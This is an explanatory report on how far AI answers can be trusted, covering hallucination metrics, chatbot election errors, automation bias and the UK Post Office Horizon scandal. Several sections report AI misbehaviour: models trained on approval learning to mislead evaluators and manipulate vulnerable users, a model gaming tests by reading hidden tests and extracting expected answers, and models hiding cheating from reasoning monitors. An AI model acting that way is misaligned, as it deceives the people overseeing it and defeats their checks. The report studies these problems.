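One test now penalises wrong answers, but its results need careful reading. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of Claude Fable 5, the model ranked first on an index that balances recalling facts against inventing them, and first on recall alone. But it ranked only 15th on how often a model admits ignorance or declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

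A low rank of that kind does not mean that more of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, answers 15 wrongly and declines 5. Another answers 40 correctly, answers 15 wrongly and declines 45. The first gives wrong answers to 75% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, and the second to only 25%. Yet 84% of the first model's answers are right, compared with 73% of the second's. Someone who only wants to know whether to believe an answer should look at the share of given answers that are right.

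Developers also use "calibration" in more than one way. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the document Anthropic published with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A model could follow that rule and still be right only 60% of the time when it states 80% confidence. A user relying on the stated figure needs to know how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence.

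### Theorems and polling stations

In autumn 2026, Claude helped produce Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof. That October, Claude was also the least accurate of the chatbots that researchers asked about how to vote.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the voting test before the US midterm elections. Researchers put common questions from Google's search suggestions, word for word, to seven AI products (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In the October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained an inaccurate or outdated fact. In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline or go to the polls on the wrong day.

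Error rates differed widely between the products. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

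Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the ordinary website, as McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

Voting rules are close to the arbitrary facts in Kalai and Vempala's argument. Nobody can deduce a registration deadline from other deadlines, and it may have changed since the model's training. Chatbots can search the web instead, but then they depend on what they find. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Many errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated themselves,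 so a second chatbot searching the same web could easily have repeated them.

In mathematics, developers can reward right answers automatically during training, and a proof assistant can reject wrong ones afterwards. This later filtering makes the contrast with voting look larger than it is, because the published proofs are only the attempts that passed a nearly perfect check, while the voting figures cover every answer the chatbots gave. Claude's agents approved false lemmas while working on Fermat's Last Theorem, so a reader who trusts the finished proof has no reason to trust an unchecked lemma from the same system as much.

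Even within politics, accuracy depends on the question. In August 2026, NPR asked chatbots about false stories from foreign propaganda campaigns, and they debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). One researcher said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That is more than double the October figure, but it also counts answers that were only incomplete.

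Getting three-quarters of answers right may be good compared with what people would have found by themselves. It is less impressive for voting deadlines, which a voter can look up on the state's election website in a couple of minutes. Voters are also worse off when a model doesn't answer. In the October test, 32% of Spanish-language voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

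### Training on people's approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes mistakes harder to spot. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the second stage of training when the reward comes from people's judgements.) They asked people to judge answers a model gave before and after this training, with three to ten minutes for each. The tasks were questions about long passages of text and programming problems, all with known answers.

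After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted, which is b in the formula for imperfect checks, rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about passages and by 18 points for the programs.

Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. On the reading questions, the trained model got better at inventing or selecting evidence and at building consistent arguments for wrong answers. On the programming problems, it wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried but failed others. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that detects models deliberately built to mislead by looking for signs inside the network, but it did not work on these models.

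They then repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had learned to choose the right answer without learning to explain it, so its explanations were often unconvincing and people marked themselves unsure. Approval can therefore rise without any gain in accuracy, and it can also fail to rise when accuracy improves.

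The models were small by today's standards, and evaluators with more time would have caught more mistakes. But the problem has since appeared in other forms. In another 2024 experiment, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

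Any fixed check can become less effective in this way once training fits the answers to it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and a check accepts all the right ones and 60 of the 200 wrong ones. Developers then train the model to pass the check, and it stops making 126 of the 140 mistakes that the check used to catch. Of those 126 answers, 63 are now right and 63 are wrong in ways that the check misses.

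| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 863 |
| Wrong answers that the check catches | 140 | 14 |
| Wrong answers that the check misses | 60 | 123 |
| Share of all answers that pass | 86.0% | 98.6% |
| Share of passing answers that are right | 93.0% | 87.5% |

The model has become more accurate, and its answers pass the check far more often, but an answer that passes is now nearly twice as likely to be wrong. Even if nine in ten of the 126 had become right, 92.6% of the passing answers would have been right, no better than before.

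The usual remedy is to judge the model by a check that its developers did not use in training. This works as long as the model cannot get at the new check. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it counts as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

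### Does the written reasoning show how the model got there?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader can check this text step by step, as an argument. If every step of a calculation is correct, so is the result, even if the model copied the result from somewhere. But to learn from the text how the model reached its answer, the reader needs to know that the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the answer.

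In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints that influence their answers. They asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switched to A, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions.

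Models trained in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer learned to follow it more than 99% of the time. In five of the six settings, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though less often. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this systematically on 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04% when it reasoned at length first.

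Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a simple hint, such as a professor's note, without writing anything down, but it can't easily carry out a long plan that way. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at METR made the hints too complicated to use without working through them, and the reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had one model look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The first model caught 95% of the cheating when it could see the other's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the other's actions. METR has also relied on an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, which, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), exposed many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

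These results greatly affect how much a reader can trust an answer because its reasoning looks clean. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers rely on something improper. If the reasoning reveals this a quarter of the time, as with Claude and the hints, then 75 of the 975 answers with clean reasoning are improper, or 7.7%, which is only slightly below the original 10%. If the reasoning reveals it 95% of the time, the figure is 5 in 905, or about 0.6%. A reader who does not know how often the reasoning reveals improper answers should take an admission of cheating seriously, but should trust an answer only slightly more when its reasoning contains no such admission.

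Developers can also ruin this source of evidence by training on it. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. They recommend leaving the reasoning out of the reward so that it stays informative, even if some of it is unpleasant. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that in a larger set of tests, monitoring the reasoning still worked much better than monitoring actions alone, and worked better when models reasoned for longer. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

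Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's *Notes* reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their good behaviour from tests of their abilities.

### Judging AI research by its output or by its process

AI systems now do research whose results people may be unable to judge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes two ways to evaluate such research. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.) Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, perhaps with other AI systems helping the human judge, as in a debate. Process-focused evaluation examines the system that did the work, to learn whether it can be relied on when its output is hard to judge.

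Output-focused evaluation is easiest when the aim is to raise a number, such as a program's speed. It is harder for experiments, which need interpretation, and hardest for conceptual research, where there may be no experiment to run. In those cases, Carlsmith writes, "humans think about it" is a comparatively weak way to evaluate the work. Help from AI may not be enough either. Carlsmith doubts that it could let the average person doing paid tasks online evaluate new research in string theory.

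In the process-focused approach, researchers study how a system's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can judge well to tasks that they judge badly. For instance, they could train a system only on physics problems that students can solve, then give it harder problems whose answers they have kept back. Honest, accurate work on those would be some reason to trust it on problems that nobody has solved. This evidence is weaker if the unsolved problems differ in kind from the test problems, as philosophical questions differ from physics. A system deliberately misleading its evaluators could also behave well wherever it expected them to check. Carlsmith therefore considers detecting such scheming especially important, but thinks that if it can be ruled out, studying behaviour could be extremely powerful, even if researchers can see little of what happens inside the network.

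An earlier essay, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, recommends training systems on steps that people endorse instead of on results, because a system that learns from a measure of results may learn to game the measure. The advice is meant for long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where good measures of results are scarce. But people can also be wrong about which steps are good, and a system trained on their approval can learn to exploit their mistakes.

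Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research done by AI could mislead people disastrously even if no system were scheming. Much of the work consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which people judge with systematic errors. Researchers can't release a dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they test substitutes, such as the system's honesty in an experiment, and must then judge how relevant those substitutes are. They also have to combine many results into one verdict on safety. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the uncertainties in those results are correlated, partly because the studies share assumptions, so ten reassuring studies may provide little more evidence than one.

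Carlsmith's partial answer is that AI systems could first do the experimental work, which people can judge better, and use it to test and improve both kinds of evaluation before anyone relies on AI for the conceptual work. This depends largely on whether people can judge the experiments well enough to notice errors that the systems make consistently. The results of Wen and colleagues give reason to doubt that they can if the systems have been trained to produce research that their judges approve of. But the people in that experiment had only minutes, while a research group could spend months on one important result.

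### What METR could and could not measure

METR mainly measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, public models have reached a time horizon of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. This figure does not justify accepting the work unchecked, because by definition half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail.

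The same report includes tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

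Staff ratings are a check of unknown quality. Other people can repeat METR's count of how many programs pass a test, but when METR asks its own researchers whether a design is useful, they may mistake an original idea for a useless one or like a design with a flaw that shows up only in use. A rising score could therefore come from better designs or from designs that appeal more to the researchers.

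Results on checkable tasks seem to overstate how well models do real work. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The companies and METR did not measure the same thing, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the gap. Even so, anyone deciding whether to accept a model's work unchecked should give more weight to its record on similar work than to a benchmark.

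METR (2026) also reached a mixed verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain about this. It relied mainly on one programming task and on information from Anthropic.

METR later had much fuller access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research there. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but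 readers who accept those conclusions have to rely largely on METR's word.

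## What happens when people and courts trust machines by default?

People who trust a machine by default tend to accept its wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones. Training and explanations often do little to prevent this. In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. For years the courts relied on figures from a faulty accounting system to convict people who ran post offices, and the defendants could not see the system's error logs.

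### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions, or to relax because it has raised no alarm, without checking other evidence. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention. These students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students with no aid missed 3%. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, about 65% took it anyway.

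The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, got its name from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. In the first, 361 people used application data to forecast how well MBA students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some made their own, and others did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether to tie a bonus to the model's next forecasts or to their own. Most of those who had seen the model's forecasts chose their own, while most of the others chose the model's. Yet people's errors on this task were 15–29% larger than the model's, and in studies about airline passengers they were nearly twice as large.

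People were more willing to use a model they could adjust. In a follow-up published in 2018, about half chose a model whose forecasts they could not change, while about 70% chose it when they could change each forecast, even by only two points.

In a 2019 paper, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people. In one experiment, people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, guesses moved 45% of the way towards the advice when it was credited to an algorithm and 30% when it was credited to people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 180 pounds would end at about 172 with the algorithm's advice and 175 with the people's.

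These results are compatible because neither Logg's participants nor the people in 2015 who preferred the model had seen the algorithm make mistakes. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and then lose trust quickly after an error, regardless of how serious it was. So a person's trust may depend more on whether they have seen the machine make a mistake than on how often it makes them.

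Some people also have a selfish reason to overrule a good machine. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker who can override an algorithm's forecast. A worker who never overrides it may find it hard to justify keeping their job, so they sometimes override forecasts that are better than their own.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. If the better of the two averaged 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would average about 77.7.

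Adding the AI improved results by about 0.46 standard deviations where people were better to begin with, but adding people worsened results by about 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better. Combining the two also worsened results in decision-making tasks. It seemed to improve them in content creation, although only about a tenth of the results came from content-creation tasks.

For a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone, the person has to know when to defer to the AI. Ferrario and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and the person is wrong, and ignoring it when the person is right and it is wrong. Someone who could always tell these cases apart would have little need for the AI's advice.

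The experiments in that review date from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly before people could consult language models. Later trials found both kinds of mistake. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model could have helped the doctors much more than it did.

Members of the public did worse still in a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), who gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a group using their usual methods, partly because they left out important symptoms. The models' scores on complete descriptions were therefore a poor guide to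 what a user would get from them.

Expertise does not prevent automation bias, as Kasparov's resignation suggests. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with recommendations from a language model, and for half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

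Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) measured how often people reject a chatbot's wrong answer. They gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and let them consult a chatbot secretly set to give either the right answer or a wrong one. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people who had no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed about 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

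Those two figures are a and b in the formula for imperfect checks. If a process is right 95% of the time and a person with these rates reviews its answers, 95.7% of the answers the person accepts will be right. A company that adds such a reviewer can truthfully say that a human approves every decision, even though the review barely improves accuracy.

Reviewers also accept more errors when rejecting one means extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

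All these trials used models that developers have since replaced. Better models make fewer mistakes, but software tests miss a larger share of them, and people may too.

People and machines can do well together if they judge separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because the two made different errors. The doctors made their diagnoses without seeing the machines' answers.

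Suppose a doctor and a program each misread 100 of 1,000 scans, including 20 that both misread. If they read the scans separately, they disagree about 160 of them, and a second doctor who reviews those has a chance to catch 80 of the program's 100 errors. If the first doctor instead sees the program's verdicts and accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the doctor notices only 20 of the program's errors.

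Relying on a machine may also weaken the skill needed to check it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

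### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this in 2021 with reading and logic questions. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across the experiments they pooled.

Fluent explanations from language models may make the problem worse. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model's response included sources or its explanation contained contradictions. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

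Sources and contradictions help because they give the reader something to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes and found that people followed wrong advice in hard mazes less often when a simple explanation made the route much quicker to check. People have little reason to check an explanation if that takes as much effort as checking the answer itself.

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also helps. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and similar measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. The most effective measures were also the least popular, so a company that wants satisfied users may not adopt them.

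### The shortfalls in the Post Office's accounts

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office generally treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt. The Post Office also had its own investigators and could bring prosecutions itself.

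A software fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could create a shortfall in a branch's accounts when no one had taken any money. In October 2015, a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, transferred £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the button again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. This made the total £32,000 instead of £8,000, a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches from the previous five years.

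Sub-postmasters who could not explain a shortfall could pay it themselves or sign accounts stating that the money was there. Signing let them open the next day but exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Many later pleaded guilty to that charge so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft.

Others fought in court and lost. Lee Castleton had called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls at his branch in Bridlington. When the Post Office sued him for about £26,000, he defended himself without a lawyer in 2007, and its legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. Seema Misra was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010 for stealing £74,000, though the money was never missing. The computer expert hired by her defence did not get the records needed to test the system.

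Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 convictions of sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2015. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts the total at over 900, including cases brought by other prosecutors. The total may rise. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support.

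### From section 69 to the presumption

Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer record as evidence had to show that the computer had been working. Under Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was admissible as evidence of a fact only if there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The computer also had to have been operating properly, or any fault had to have left the document's accuracy unaffected.

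Courts did not ask for much proof that computers were reliable. In 1992, the House of Lords upheld a shoplifting conviction that relied on till records, and held that a store detective familiar with the tills could testify that they worked. In 1994, magistrates convicted John Munden, a police officer, of attempted deception after he complained about cash-machine withdrawals he said he had not made. The case against him depended on his building society's assurance that its computers were secure. Munden won his appeal in 1996, after the building society refused to let a defence expert examine its systems.

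The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without a replacement. It thought that the section served no useful purpose, and that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or came from data entry mistakes. Horizon shows the flaw in this argument, because a shortfall of £24,000 is immediately obvious but looks the same whether a software fault or theft caused it.

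Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 courts went back to a common-law presumption that judges had developed in earlier cases about machines such as breath testers. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

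According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for this repeal when the Law Commission consulted on it. Prosecutions based on Horizon began the same year as the repeal, but the evidence that it caused the convictions is weaker than the timing suggests. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that its author knows of no case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption.

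Section 69 might not have protected the defendants either. For years after its repeal, Fujitsu's witnesses still used a version of the section's wording to state that the system had been operating properly. A court in 1998 would probably have accepted such a statement. The old rule would have helped only if a judge had also made Fujitsu show what the statement was based on.

### Why defendants could not rebut it

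Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and a separate record of problems that branches had reported. Defendants looking for a reason to doubt a shortfall would naturally have started there, but they could not search either one. They could ask a court to order disclosure, but a judge would want to know why the records were relevant, and the best evidence of that was in the records themselves. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, says that courts often refuse such orders when computer evidence is in dispute.

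Sub-postmasters could not easily pool what they knew. Many recall the helpline or an investigator telling them that nobody else was having problems. Each had stopped trusting Horizon after seeing what they believed were its errors. Judges and juries had not had that experience, and they saw only one unexplained shortfall at a time.

The convictions also made Horizon's record look better. Whenever a court blamed a shortfall on theft, the shortfall no longer looked like a possible software error. The Post Office could then cite its successful prosecutions as evidence that the system was sound, without checking Horizon's figures independently.

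A shortfall reported by a highly reliable accounting system can still be weak evidence of theft. Suppose that 14,000 branches each close their accounts once a month, producing 168,000 sets of accounts a year. Suppose also that a software fault creates a large false shortfall in one set in 10,000, and theft causes a real one in one set in 5,000. There would be about 17 false shortfalls a year and 34 real ones. The software would be correct for about 99.99% of the accounts, but if every shortfall led to an accusation, about a third of the people accused would be innocent.

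### What the High Court and the inquiry found

In 2019, after 555 claimants sued the Post Office together, Mr Justice Fraser became the first judge to examine Horizon thoroughly. He had the error records, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing, and heard an expert for each side. He found that the original system, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its replacement was better but still had a significant number of bugs. Both versions had produced false shortfalls.

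Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had long denied this. Its expert calculated that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses, because few of the many accounts Horizon had processed were known to have gone wrong. Fraser rejected the calculation and compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was robust to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

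In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more all at once in 2024, because reviewing them one by one would have taken years.

A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published its first volume in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The volume also reports that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

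### The case for keeping some presumption

Courts use computer records in a great many cases, and most of those records are never disputed. If every prosecutor had to call an expert on every speed camera, till and phone, trials would take longer and cost more, and guilty people would go free because someone had lost a maintenance record. The Ministry of Justice warns particularly about the effect on driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers.

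Suppose a type of speed camera is wrong once in 10,000 cases, and courts hear 100,000 such cases a year. Requiring a £300 expert statement in each case would cost £30 million and prevent at most ten wrongful convictions, or £3 million for each. In the accounting example, 51 people are accused each year. Examining each case properly, at £20,000 a case, would cost about £1 million and could save up to 17 innocent people, or £60,000 each. A presumption that makes sense for the camera may therefore be indefensible for the accounting system.

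Simple devices also come with better evidence that they are working. The breath-testing machines in British police stations test themselves on a gas of known alcohol content before and after a driver's samples and print the results, so the driver can see whether the machine passed. Horizon gave sub-postmasters no comparable evidence.

The main proposals for reform are meant to keep this distinction. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, recommends three levels of scrutiny, with the lowest for regulated devices and the highest for complex AI. It would also move the burden of proof to the prosecution and treat a technology's known errors as evidence that may help the defence.

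The IALS recommendations, co-written by the reliability specialist Bev Littlewood, would first require the party relying on the computer to disclose records such as its list of known errors and its audit reports. That party would have to prove the system's reliability only if those records were missing or gave grounds for doubt. This seems the better starting point, because a court doesn't have to decide in advance which systems are complex. It also takes little work for an organisation that keeps good records.

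A rule proposed for United States federal courts takes a similar approach to machine output that no expert witness presents. According to the bar association CABA, the output would have to meet the same standards as an expert's testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule would exempt "simple scientific instruments". An advisory committee reviewed the proposal in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

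### Where the law stands in late 2026

Parliament has not removed the presumption. In a consultation that ran from January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked whether it was still suitable and how hard it was to rebut. The ministry suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. It suggested excluding breathalyser readings and evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

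In March 2026, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. Its text, given in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Routine cases would have continued much as before, since most defendants would not dispute the record.

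James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, met the minister, Alison Levitt, and came away thinking that she wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, rather than through legislation. He also relayed her comparison with other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India requires authentication by a strict procedure. He observed that the criminal courts in those countries continue to function.

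Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, saying that much would depend on the details of the rules and the guidance for prosecutors. The bill became law in May without it.

Changing the procedure rules may not be enough to remove the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record that in June the committee agreed its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same is true of computer evidence, the committee could require prosecutors to disclose error logs but could not abolish the presumption. Disclosure would still be a large improvement, because it would give defendants the means to rebut the presumption.

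Beeban Kidron, another peer, asked in the March debate how someone accused because of a glitch could make a case "without having proper access to the system". The question also applied to Capture, an accounting program that predated Horizon and ran on floppy disks. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, said that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over a Capture conviction. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

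### Who pays for mistakes and who holds the evidence

The Post Office had little financial reason to look for faults in Horizon. If the software showed a false shortfall, the sub-postmaster paid it, so the Post Office gained from some of the errors and would have lost money by searching for them thoroughly. It also controlled access to the evidence. According to Beamish, it spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position. The public has since paid more than £1 billion in compensation. According to Parallel Parliament, a peer was still asking in February 2026 what Fujitsu had done to repay taxpayers.

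Disputes over cash machine withdrawals show how the burden of proof affects banks' behaviour. In 1980, Dorothy Judd told a New York court that she had been at work when someone withdrew $800 from her account, and the court believed her over Citibank's computer records. American law generally makes the bank prove that the customer authorised a disputed withdrawal. British banks could more easily dismiss customers' complaints as mistakes or lies. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that this made British banks careless, and that they suffered more fraud than American banks despite spending more on security.

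Holding people responsible for relying on a machine's wrong answer can also be right, if they can easily check it. In 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim in which the claimant's side cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had researched them with AI, and his solicitor had not checked them. The court held the solicitor responsible because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes, whereas Misra had no way to look up Horizon's faults.

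Companies that publish AI-written answers would like their users to bear this risk too. In 2026, Google defended itself in a German court over false statements in its AI search summaries by arguing that users know not to trust such text blindly. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) reports that the court rejected this defence because nothing had indicated to readers that the content might be unreliable.
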